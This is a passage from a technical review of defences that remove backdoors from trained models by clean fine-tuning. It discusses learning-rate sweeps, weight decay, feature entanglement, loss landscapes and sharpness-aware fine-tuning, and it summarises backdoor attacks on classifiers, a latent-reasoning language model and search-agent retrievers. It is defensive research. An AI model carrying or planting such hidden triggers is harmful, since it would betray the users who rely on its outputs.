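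The learning rate of the original training can also distort the comparison. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet models at a constant rate of 0.01, because the scheduled reductions come only after training ends. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore completes the training, and it raised the WaNet control's accuracy by 1.99 points. When Xu and colleagues changed the schedule so that the rate declined during training, the control started at 94.2% accuracy instead of 91.5%. Fine-tuning and two related defences then lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.78 points, whereas they had raised it by 1.84 under the constant rate.

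The three defences removed BadNets in all 33 tests when the original training had ended at a low learning rate, but in only 15 of 33 when the rate had stayed at 0.01. This may be because a backdoor learned with large steps is already stable under steps of that size. If so, what counts as a high learning rate depends on how the attacker trained the model, which the defender may not know.

### Two learning-rate sweeps from 2026

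In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) ran a learning-rate sweep with matched controls on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene changes after each action. A user trains a controller inside the simulator, in this case to make a simulated figure walk. The backdoor makes the controller fail when a trigger appears in its view. Before any repair, the average return (total reward per episode) was 961 without the trigger and 42 with it.

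Riaño and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored world model and a clean one on clean data, then trained a new controller in each. The table shows the returns.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Control, no trigger | Control, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
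| Reduced | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Reduced | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 890 | 865 |
| Reduced | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

At the lowest rate, the control walks equally well with and without the trigger, so the trigger alone does no harm and the failures come from the backdoor. At a rate of 0.001 with the full data, the control has lost about a tenth of its return, but the backdoor still works. The gap between clean and triggered performance closes only at 0.003, where the control's return has fallen from 957 to 156. With less data, the gap closes at that rate because neither model can do the task any more. Measuring only the gap would make this look like a successful repair.

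This favours the view that large steps damage everything, but the evidence is weak. At a learning rate of 0.003 with the full data, the same fine-tuning left the backdoored model with a return of 648 and the clean control with 156. The backdoor doesn't obviously explain why the clean model was damaged more. Training at that rate may be unstable, and Riaño and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between runs. They also tested only three rates, so a useful one could lie between 0.001 and 0.003. They didn't test a cyclical schedule with a gentler second phase, which in super-fine-tuning is supposed to protect ordinary performance.

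The other sweep appears more favorable to high learning rates. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) planted a backdoor in a small language model that reasons through internal vectors instead of written steps. Parekh then fine-tuned the model on 9,000 clean examples for 25 passes, with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The table shows the final ASR on 100 test inputs.

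| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

The attack used a learning rate of 0.00003. The backdoor survived fine-tuning at the same rate but weakened at about three times that rate, which fits the explanation suggested above for the BadNets results.

Oddly, the backdoor was stronger after fine-tuning with a little weight decay than with none (69% against 33%), while a lot of weight decay removed it (0%). If the clean fine-tuning used the same optimiser and batch size as the attack, even the strongest setting would shrink an otherwise unused weight by only about 7% over the whole run, and the weaker one by less than 1%. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause of the increase, so the 0% result needs repeating before anyone relies on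 it.

Clean accuracy stayed at 99% or 100% in all nine settings, which suggests, though only weakly, that a suitable learning rate can remove a backdoor without general damage. The evidence is weak because Parekh had no clean control in this experiment, and a model with near-perfect accuracy on one task could still have become worse at others, as could CLIP. A fair test would involve fine-tuning a model without the backdoor for the same 25 passes, repeating both runs with several random seeds, and measuring both models on other tasks and on inputs with and without the trigger. If the control kept its abilities at the learning rate that removed the backdoor, there would be good reason to think that large steps can remove a backdoor selectively.

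## The view that clean loss alone leaves the backdoor in place

The second view of clean retraining is that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes a backdoored model because the model already classifies clean inputs well. The clean loss is therefore low, its gradient is small, and the weights that store the backdoor keep roughly the values the attacker gave them. Large learning rates force these weights to change more. Even *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, whose theory supports the first view, notes that earlier studies had found fine-tuning ineffective on static models, whose data don't change.

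Wei, Liu and Zha, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, write down the loss that a defender would ideally minimise:

L_ideal(θ) = L_clean(θ) − L_backdoor(θ)

Lowering this quantity keeps the model accurate on clean inputs and makes it less likely to predict the attacker's label on triggered ones. But the defender needs the trigger and the target label to compute the second term, and has neither. Vanilla fine-tuning minimises only the first term, the loss on clean data, which does not penalise a working backdoor.

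### The argument with two weights

The earlier example with two weights is the extreme case. The ordinary task uses the weight u, and the weight v stores the backdoor, which the attack has set to v = 1. The clean loss is u²/2, which does not depend on v, so training on that loss alone leaves v at 1 whatever the learning rate. Adding weight decay of strength λ pulls v towards zero, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate.

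This pull is very weak at normal settings. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. The momentum makes each step about ten times as effective in the long run. Their 100 passes through 2,500 images, in batches of 256, take 1,000 steps, during which v would fall from 1 to 0.99. Halving v would take about 69,000 steps, or 6,900 passes.

They also tried pulling the weights toward zero much more strongly, by adding γ times the sum of the squared weights to the clean loss. The table shows their results for two attacks alongside the value of v that the example predicts after 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate.

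| Penalty γ | Predicted v | Blended: accuracy | Blended: ASR | LF: accuracy | LF: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 92.5% | 82.2% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 92.8% | 74.1% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.36 | 91.8% | 7.7% | 91.8% | 33.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 89.1% | 1.2% | 90.5% | 13.6% |
| 0.05 | below 0.001 | 28.4% | 1.6% | 35.9% | 17.1% |

Both backdoors weaken as the predicted v shrinks. But the penalty also shrinks the weights used for the ordinary task, and at 0.05 the model can hardly classify anything. Zhu and colleagues found that the right strength differed between attacks, so a defender who can't measure the ASR would have trouble choosing it. The agreement with the example may be partly a coincidence. This network rescales the outputs of its neurons, which cancels much of the direct effect of shrinking their weights. Each training step also changes the direction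 of smaller weights more, so the penalty may have worked partly by acting like a higher learning rate.

In a linear classifier, the gradient from each input is a multiple of that input, so clean inputs with no component in some direction can't change the classifier's weight along it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) constructs an attack on linear models from a single poisoned example, which is a chosen direction multiplied by a chosen strength. For deep networks, the paper cites earlier work that identified orthogonal gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. If the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses are orthogonal, a small step that lowers one loss has almost no effect on the other.

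A result from text retrieval suggests that two backdoors can be just as independent of each other. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies AI search agents whose retriever, the model that selects documents for a query, contains a backdoor. The trigger cut the system's F1 score, a measure of answer quality, from 54.0% to 25.6%. Fine-tuning the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes left a large gap between the two scores. The experimenters then planted a second backdoor and trained it away. The document it promoted went from winning 100% of test comparisons to winning none, but the original backdoor survived. In the Llama 3 experiments described earlier, by contrast, removing one backdoor weakened others.

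### Small gradients in the last layer

Zhu and colleagues looked inside the model whose Blended backdoor still worked on 82.22% of triggered images after 100 passes. They examined the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. To find out which of these the backdoor relied on, they used a measure from earlier work called trigger-activated change (TAC):

TAC(k) = average over clean images x of ‖a_k(x̃) − a_k(x)‖

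Here a_k(x) is the output of neuron k for the clean image x, and x̃ is the same image with the trigger added. A neuron with a high TAC responds strongly to the trigger. Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate TAC, so it is useful to researchers but not to defenders.

After fine-tuning, the triggered images still formed a cluster in the model's features. The norm (overall size) of most neurons' weights had changed only slightly. The gradients on a batch of 256 clean images were very small, and similar in size for neurons with high and low TAC.

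The last finding only partly fits the two-weight example. In that example, and in *Fine-Pruning*'s explanation, the clean gradient is missing only where the backdoor is stored, whereas Zhu and colleagues found too little gradient everywhere. Their evidence is also narrower than their conclusion, because they measured the gradients only on the first batch of the first pass, for one attack. Stable norms also don't prove that the weights stayed the same, since a neuron's weights can change direction without changing their norm.

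Vanilla fine-tuning removed many backdoors, although all of them should survive if clean loss generally provides no gradient to remove them. Across ten attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 38.81%, but few attacks were near the average. Blended, SSBA and LF stayed above 80%, while WaNet and two versions of BadNets fell below 2%, SIG fell to 5.74% and LC fell to 10.76%.

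The SIG and LC attacks are the best evidence for this view. Both are clean-label attacks, which poison only images of the target class, so a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 alters all 5,000 of them. The target class was aeroplanes (class 0), so the backdoored models had been trained on no unaltered aeroplanes and started with a clean accuracy of only about 84.5%. Clean fine-tuning therefore had a lot to correct, and it removed most of the backdoor while raising accuracy to about 90.4%. At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the aeroplanes were clean and the models started at about 93.4%. The same fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 96.29% for LC and 92.41% for SIG.

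The same two attacks disappear when the model fits clean data badly and survive when it fits clean data well, as the argument predicts. The argument doesn't explain why BadNets and WaNet also disappeared, since their models began with around 92% or 93% accuracy on clean data.

### Entangled features

Min and colleagues attribute the problem to how a network represents triggered images. Besides vanilla fine-tuning, they tested linear probing, which freezes the feature extractor and retrains the final linear classifier. Their clean set was 1,000 images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

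When the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data (5% for LC), linear probing brought the attack success rate (ASR) of all four attacks tested below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It did better than fine-tuning the whole network. At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, linear probing didn't reduce the average ASR, which was 89.94% before and 90.91% afterwards. Vanilla fine-tuning left an average of 74.36%, but this overstates its effect because the average includes SSBA, which was already weak at these rates. BadNets and LC stayed above 94% in every case.

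To see what had changed, Min and colleagues plotted the features of models with the Blended attack using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours tend to stay together. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a group clearly separate from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two were mixed together, which Min and colleagues call entanglement.

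Linear probing can't separate entangled images. The final classifier scores each class by w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features that the frozen extractor computes for an image x, and w is the weight vector for the class. If a triggered cat has nearly the same features as a clean aeroplane, any w that gives the aeroplane a high score also gives the cat one, so separating them requires changing the features. Vanilla fine-tuning can change the features, but Min and colleagues found that it didn't change them enough. They tested this explanation by forcing larger changes, which lowered the ASR and led to their remedy, feature shift tuning (FST).

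Entanglement is a better explanation for why linear probing fails at low poisoning rates than for why it succeeds at high ones. Suppose triggered images activate one feature that no clean image activates. The two groups are then perfectly separate, but the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the classifier's weight on that feature is zero, so the weight does not change, like v in the example. Clean training can lower the weight only if some clean images from classes other than the target class also activate the feature. A clean image of a cat that activates it slightly gets a slightly higher score for "aeroplane", and training on that image pushes the weight down.

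To remove a backdoor, linear probing needs triggered images to lie apart from the target class and still have something in common with clean images of other classes. A t-SNE plot can't establish the second condition because it shows which points are neighbours but distorts directions and distances. Separation from the target class isn't enough on its own. In the Blended model that Zhu and colleagues examined, which had a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed their own cluster, yet vanilla fine-tuning still failed.

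The two papers also conflict on Blended and SSBA. At 10%, Min and colleagues removed both with vanilla fine-tuning, while Zhu and colleagues still had ASRs of 82.22% and 90.04%, respectively, despite having more than twice as many clean images. Min and colleagues mixed in the Blended picture at a strength of 0.2, against 0.1 for Zhu and colleagues, which may have given it more distinctive features, but this can't explain the SSBA results. The learning rate in the original training is a better candidate. Min and colleagues started at 0.1, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 for both the original training and fine-tuning. The BadNets results in *TARE* suggest that backdoors trained at a constant 0.01 resist fine-tuning better, though neither paper tested this explanation.

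### Along the line and past the end

The third diagnosis follows the model's path through weight space. Wei and colleagues took the original backdoored weights θ_init and the weights θ_ft that vanilla fine-tuning reached, and measured both losses along the straight line through them:

θ_t = θ_init + t · (θ_ft − θ_init), for t from 0 to 2

The value t measures how far the weights have moved along the straight line from the backdoored model (t = 0) through the fine-tuned one (t = 1), so at t = 2 they have moved twice as far as fine-tuning took them. Wei and colleagues tested the BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA attacks. They used all the clean data available to them, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of any remaining backdoor.

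Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily for every attack. The backdoor loss rose for BadNets and stayed flat for the other three, including WaNet, which Zhu and colleagues had removed almost completely. Past t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, with little effect on the clean loss. Wei and colleagues conclude from this that the model starts in a "backdoor region", a neighbourhood of the original weights where the backdoor loss is low, and that vanilla fine-tuning gets stuck inside it. Their remedy, distance-driven detoxification (D3), pushes the weights further from their original values.

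The name describes the failure more than it explains it. Any model with a working backdoor has such a region around it, because very small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. The experiment further shows that the region is large enough to contain the whole path of ordinary fine-tuning, and that this path leads towards the region's edge.

This counts against the two-weight example as a literal description of these networks. In the example, clean training changes only u, so the line from the original to the fine-tuned weights stays at v = 1, and the backdoor loss would stay flat however far one followed the line. In the real networks, fine-tuning evidently had moved the model in a direction that harms the backdoor, though not far enough. The steady fall in clean loss also means that the models still had something to learn from the clean data, but learning it was not enough to remove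 three of the four backdoors.

Wei and colleagues support the result with a short calculation. Assume that the original weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, so that its slope there is zero. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss by its slope and curvature at one point, then gives:

L_backdoor(θ_t) − L_backdoor(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) · dᵀHd

Here d is the displacement θ_ft − θ_init, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of the loss, H is positive semi-definite, so dᵀHd is never negative. Wei and colleagues infer that the backdoor loss grows roughly in proportion to t².

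It is reasonable to assume that the backdoored model is approximately at a minimum of the clean loss. The attacker trained it on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and at a minimum of the combined loss, the slopes of the clean and poisoned losses must cancel, but neither has to be zero. However, a backdoor that works almost every time has a poisoned loss close to zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope of that loss must also be close to zero. Since the two slopes cancel, the slope of the clean loss must be close to zero too.

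A positive semi-definite Hessian means that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, but it may not curve at all in some. To second order, moving away therefore can't strengthen the backdoor, but it doesn't necessarily weaken it, because that depends on the direction. For example, if the backdoor loss is (v − 1)²/2, the curvature is zero in the direction of u and 1 in the direction of v. Clean fine-tuning moves only u, so dᵀHd is zero and the predicted growth is zero for every t. In their 2024 preprint, Wei and colleagues wrote that the loss "curves upwards in every direction", which is stronger than what they had derived. The 2025 version drops this wording and presents the expansion only as a local, conceptual aid.

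A t² curve does not match the measurements either. It would complete a quarter of its rise by t = 1, where three of the four measured curves were still flat. The usual classification loss can produce the observed shape on its own. Suppose that the attacker's label scores 10 points above the next-highest label at t = 0, and that this lead shrinks by 5 points per unit of t. The loss, log(1 + e^(−lead)), is then 0.00005 at t = 0, 0.007 at t = 1 and 0.69 at t = 2. Fine-tuning has removed half of the lead by t = 1 without visibly changing the loss or the ASR. If this is what happened, the fine-tuned models were closer to losing their backdoors than the flat curves suggest.

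There are other accounts of how the loss curves around a backdoored model. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) removes backdoors by re-optimising the model towards smooth minima, where the loss curves gently. That approach makes most sense if the backdoor has left the model in a sharp minimum, which the two-weight example doesn't allow for because its loss is flat along v.

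### Does heavier poisoning make a backdoor harder to remove?

Min and colleagues found light poisoning much harder to remove than heavy poisoning. The convex theory described earlier implies the opposite, because heavier poisoning moves a model further from the clean solution and clean training should need longer to bring it back. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, heavier poisoning of the initial training data shortened a backdoor's survival, but heavier poisoning of a later update lengthened it.

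In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, halving the poisoning rate from 10% to 5% made little difference for seven of the ten attacks, with the average ASR after vanilla fine-tuning rising only from 48% to 51%. The average over all ten attacks rose from 38.81% to 64.24%, which seems to support Min and colleagues, but about two thirds of that rise comes from SIG and LC, whose models were a special case at 10%. Another quarter comes from the Trojan attack, on which fine-tuning was erratic. At 10% poisoning, it left an ASR of 35.50% with 2,500 clean images and 99.61% with 5,000. The comparison can't be extended to 1%, because the fine-tuning figures printed for that rate are identical to those for 5% for all ten attacks, presumably through a copying error.

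Evidence from outside image classification is mixed. In *PBP* (2024), a study of backdoors in malware detectors, FST brought the ASR close to zero when the poisoning rate was between 2% and 5%. Two simpler methods that reset the final classifier before retraining did well at low poisoning rates, with an ASR of 0% in the best case, but their results varied widely between settings.

The theory conflicts less with these experiments than it seems to, because it applies only where the two tasks compete for the same weights. If the backdoor has its own weight, like v, the poisoning rate doesn't affect how far the backdoor is from removal, and other factors can determine whether fine-tuning removes it.

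Min and colleagues propose that fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates because the backdoor is entangled with clean features. In their account, a network trained on few poisoned examples maps triggered images onto the features it already uses for the target class, whereas one trained on many builds separate features for the trigger. Another possibility is that heavy poisoning damages ordinary performance and so gives clean training more to correct. This explanation fits SIG and LC at 10% well but fits Blended poorly. The Blended models that Min and colleagues trained had nearly the same clean accuracy at poisoning rates of 0.5% (94.45%) and 10% (94.36%), yet fine-tuning removed the backdoor only at 10%.

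How completely the model has learned the backdoor may matter too, and could explain why the results for evolving models were mixed. When a backdoor is planted during a single update, the model makes only five passes through the data, so more poison may help it learn the backdoor more thoroughly and make the backdoor last longer. Over a full training run, even a low poisoning rate may be enough for the model to learn the trigger completely, in which case heavier poisoning would have no advantage. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

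One experiment could separate these explanations. Raising the poisoning rate nearly always increases both the number of different poisoned images and their total weight in the training loss. To vary these separately, an experimenter could train three models on 50,000 images with the same trigger, architecture and learning-rate schedule. The first would have 5,000 poisoned images, the second would have 500, each counted ten times in the loss, and the third would have 500, each counted once. The theory depends on the weight of the poisoned data in the loss, so it predicts that the first two backdoors will last about equally long, and longer than the third. If the variety of poisoned images from which the network builds its features matters instead, the second backdoor should last about as long as the third.

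A fourth model would test entanglement. It would be trained on 5,000 poisoned images, with an extra penalty that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. Min and colleagues tested FST against some existing attacks of this kind. If entanglement is what makes a lightly poisoned model hard to repair, this heavily poisoned one should be just as hard to repair. The experimenter should measure entanglement directly, by training a linear classifier to tell triggered images from clean images of the target class, rather than relying on a t-SNE plot.

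All four models would have to start fine-tuning with the same clean loss, which the experimenter could arrange by choosing when to stop the original training. The experimenter would then fine-tune each model for the same number of steps and repeat the runs over several random seeds. If the differences between the models disappeared, the cause would be how much clean loss was left to reduce, and the poisoning rate would matter only because it changes how well the model fits clean data.

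## Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

A backdoored model may resist clean fine-tuning because the clean loss has almost no gradient left. One remedy is FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023. At every training step, the defender shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the clean loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. FT-SAM combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that other researchers had developed to help models perform better on new data.

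### Sharp minima and SAM

A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move slightly away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. For example, if the loss is c·w²/2 for a single weight w, the minimum is at w = 0 and the curvature is c. Moving w by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if c is 1, but by 0.5 if c is 100. The loss at the minimum is zero in both cases, so you can't tell from it which minimum is sharper.

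SAM minimises the worst loss near the current weights instead of the loss at those weights:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ε is a small change to all the weights, called the perturbation, and the budget ρ limits its size. Finding the worst perturbation exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates the loss by its slope:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w)

This is largest when ε points along the gradient and uses the whole budget, which gives

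ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The training step is then w ← w − η∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate. It uses the gradient at the perturbed weights w + ε but starts from the original weights w.

The gradient sets only the direction of ε, whose length is always ρ. A backdoored model's gradient on clean data is tiny, but ε still moves the weights a distance of ρ, to a point where the clean loss may be much steeper.

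### The adaptive perturbation

FT-SAM changes how the budget works. It uses a scaling matrix with the absolute values of the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

T = diag(|w₁|, |w₂|, …, |w_d|)

The problem becomes

min over w of [ max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The constraint is (ε₁/w₁)² + … + (ε_d/w_d)² ≤ ρ². It limits the proportional change in the weights, so a large weight can move further than a small one. Zhu and colleagues took the idea from ASAM, a variant of SAM whose measure of flatness doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but plain SAM would treat the two versions differently.

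The solution takes three steps:

1. Define a rescaled perturbation ε̃ = T⁻¹ε, so that ε = Tε̃ and the constraint becomes ‖ε̃‖ ≤ ρ.
2. Approximate the loss by its slope, L(w + Tε̃) ≈ L(w) + ε̃ᵀT∇L(w). This is largest when ε̃ points along T∇L(w) and has length ρ, so ε̃ = ρ · T∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖.
3. Multiply by T to return to the original scale:

ε = ρ · T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

For weights of 4 and 1, a gradient of (0.1, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, T∇L is (0.4, 0.1), with length 0.412, and T²∇L is (1.6, 0.1). The perturbation is 0.1 × (1.6, 0.1) / 0.412, or about (0.388, 0.024). Plain SAM would change both weights by 0.071. The adaptive version moves the larger weight 16 times as far as the smaller one because the formula squares the ratio between them. The larger weight changes by 9.7% and the smaller by 2.4%.

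The budgets of the two versions aren't comparable. For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 with the scaling and 0.5 without it. With the scaling, the budget limits the proportional change across all the weights together, so a ρ of 2 spread evenly over a network with about 11 million weights would change each one by about 0.06%.

### How the perturbation could weaken a backdoor

In the simplest two-weight example from earlier sections, the clean loss doesn't depend on θ₂, the weight that controls the backdoor. FT-SAM would not remove the backdoor in this case, because the gradient for θ₂ is zero at the original weights and at any perturbed ones. Scaling by weight size can enlarge a small gradient, but it has no effect on a zero gradient.

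The outcome changes if the backdoor makes the clean loss steeper, as in the example used to explain large learning rates. Let the clean loss be

L_clean(θ₁, θ₂) = ½(θ₁ − 1)²(1 + θ₂²)

This is the same loss with its minimum moved from θ₁ = 0 to θ₁ = 1, because a proportional budget would barely perturb a weight close to zero. Fine-tuning starts at θ₁ = 1.1 and θ₂ = 1, where the backdoor works. As before, vanilla fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the backdoor intact.

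With FT-SAM and a budget of 0.5, the first perturbation moves θ₁ from 1.1 to about 1.65 and raises the gradient for θ₂ from 0.01 to about 0.43. As training continues, θ₁ stays near 1, but each perturbation still moves it by about half its value. Every step then shrinks θ₂ by roughly 2.5% or more, so it falls below 0.1 within 100 steps. The clean loss never rises above its starting value of 0.01.

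A large learning rate removed the backdoor in the earlier example by temporarily breaking the model's ordinary performance. FT-SAM uses the high loss at the perturbed weights without moving the model there. However, both methods assume that the backdoor adds curvature to the clean loss, and an attacker who controls the training could in principle look for weights where it doesn't.

Gradients in a real network behave somewhat like this. Zhu and colleagues compared the first batch of vanilla fine-tuning with the first batch of FT-SAM on the same backdoored model. FT-SAM's gradients were much larger, and largest for neurons with a high TAC, which measures how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger. A larger budget also produced larger average gradients across the attacks they examined. The Blended model's backdoor had survived 100 passes of vanilla fine-tuning, but FT-SAM reduced the ASR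 from 97.71% to 28.26% after one pass and to 5.0% after seven.

### Do neurons with large weights carry the backdoor?

Another reason Zhu and colleagues perturb large weights more is that they expect the backdoor to sit mainly in neurons with large weight norms. They suspect that these neurons let the trigger's features override normal ones. They plotted weight norm against TAC for the neurons of the last convolutional layer, and the two rose together in the models for all ten attacks.

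That is a correlation, and part of it might appear in a network with no backdoor. A convolutional neuron's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so doubling its weights doubles its response to the trigger and to any other change in the image. Zhu and colleagues don't report the same plot for a clean model, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the backdoor. They also didn't measure how shrinking only the neurons with large norms affects the ASR.

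FT-SAM lowered weight norms overall, and lowered them most in the neurons with the highest TAC. Zhu and colleagues present this as an explanation for the method's success. But FT-SAM perturbs large weights most by design, so neurons with large weights might change most whether or not they carry the backdoor.

Removing the scaling matrix is a better test of its importance. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found an average ASR of 4.19% without the scaling and 2.47% with it, compared with 38.81% for vanilla fine-tuning. Plain SAM thus achieved about 95% of the full method's reduction in ASR. The scaling raised average accuracy from 91.01% to 92.10% and helped most against the Trojan attack, where it cut the ASR from 14.02% to 4.12%. Against Blended, it increased the ASR from 2.44% to 4.91%.

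This makes the theory about large neurons less important to the method than its presentation suggests. It doesn't refute the theory, because plain SAM also tended to perturb neurons with large norms more, though this tendency was weaker.

Shrinking weights in general doesn't explain the result either. Against LF, the direct penalty on weight size described in the previous section left an ASR of 13.6% at 90.5% accuracy, compared with 3.81% at 91.07% for FT-SAM.

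### Results against ten attacks

For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 5% of it as a clean set. Vanilla fine-tuning and FT-SAM both used a learning rate of 0.01, with 100 passes on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes) and 50 on GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives average clean accuracy and then average ASR, in per cent, for two network architectures.

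| Dataset | Network | No defence | Vanilla fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.24 / 95.71 | 91.83 / 38.81 | 92.10 / 2.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN | 87.90 / 87.42 | 89.60 / 16.35 | 89.22 / 2.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreAct-ResNet18 | 56.35 / 89.64 | 55.75 / 41.76 | 52.18 / 1.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG19-BN | 50.98 / 81.65 | 51.64 / 52.19 | 50.68 / 1.49 |
| GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.35 / 97.71 | 98.09 / 62.43 | 97.02 / 0.57 |

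The CIFAR-10 averages cover ten attacks. The averages for the other datasets cover eight, because SIG and LC can't poison 10% of a dataset when no single class makes up that much of it. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, FT-SAM left every attack with an ASR of 5% or less. It reduced LF from 99.06% to 3.81% and SSBA from 97.07% to 2.80%, whereas vanilla fine-tuning left both at 90% or more.

The apparent rise in average accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from SIG and LC, whose models started with unusually low accuracy. For the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered accuracy by about half a point on average. Accuracy fell further on Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, by 4.17 points, compared with 0.60 for vanilla fine-tuning. The 4.17-point drop amounts to about one in fourteen of the model's correct answers, although Zhu and colleagues call it slight.

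I-BAU, the unlearning defence, came closest to FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 5.73%, but its accuracy was almost four points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, its average ASR was 60.54%.

FT-SAM needed few clean images in these tests. With 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), its average ASR was 2.2%, compared with 48.3% for vanilla fine-tuning. FT-SAM's accuracy averaged 90.4%, about 1.7 points lower than with 2,500 images.

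Zhu and colleagues also tried FT-SAM as the second stage of defences that begin by pruning. Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with FT-SAM after the pruning stage of *Fine-Pruning* cut the ASR of the LC attack from 78.72% to 33.76%. After ANP, a defence that removes neurons sensitive to small changes, FT-SAM cut the ASR of LF from 63.33% to 4.00%. They present this as evidence that FT-SAM can strengthen other defences. Their figures also show that pruning can weaken FT-SAM. FT-SAM alone left LC at 3.52% and SSBA at 2.80%, compared with 33.76% and 14.73% when it followed the pruning stage of *Fine-Pruning*.

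The FT-SAM paper also checked the repaired models with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. In a picture of a deer, the highlighted area moved from the trigger to the deer's head after fine-tuning. The paper concludes that FT-SAM eliminated the backdoor, but a Grad-CAM map can't rule out that the backdoor was only suppressed.

### Choosing the perturbation budget

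A small perturbation budget ρ may leave the backdoor in place, and a large one can reduce accuracy, especially when clean data is scarce. Zhu and colleagues varied ρ from 1 to 8 against four attacks and concluded that a wide range of values works, although small values removed less of the Blended and LF backdoors.

Even so, the budget ρ varied by model. For PreAct-ResNet18, it was 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on the other two datasets, while for VGG19-BN it was 6 on all three. Since a defender can't measure the attack success rate, the safest choice may be the largest budget that keeps accuracy acceptable.

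### Weaker results at low poisoning rates

Zhu and colleagues also tested FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 at lower poisoning rates, tuning the budget between 2 and 10. The average ASR after the defence was 3.91% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 3.21% at 1%, with accuracy above 92.6% in both cases. Many of the backdoors at 1% were weaker before the defence, when their average ASR was 75.59%, compared with 92.63% at 5%. The lower ASR after the defence therefore doesn't mean that they were easier to remove.

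Min and colleagues got much worse results from a similar method, which they used as a baseline for their own defence. The code for FT-SAM wasn't public when they finished their study, so they wrote a simplified version, FT+SAM, which replaces the optimiser in vanilla fine-tuning with SAM. With FT+SAM, the average ASR was 22.09% on CIFAR-10, 22.68% on GTSRB and 58.47% on Tiny ImageNet.

FT+SAM also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. (The paper prints an average accuracy of 90.07%, but the individual results average 92.07%, so the printed figure is probably a typing error.)

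The CIFAR-10 average combines 19 tests at poisoning rates from 0.3% to 5%. Both papers tested six of the same attacks at 5% and 1%, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the ASR after each defence, in per cent.

| Attack | FT-SAM, 5% poison | FT+SAM, 5% poison | FT-SAM, 1% poison | FT+SAM, 1% poison | FT+SAM, 0.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
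| Blended | 8.3 | 40.8 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 29.3 |
| WaNet | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| SSBA | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| SIG | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 61.9 |
| LC | 5.7 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 27.9 | 84.4 |
| Average | 3.6 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 36.9 |

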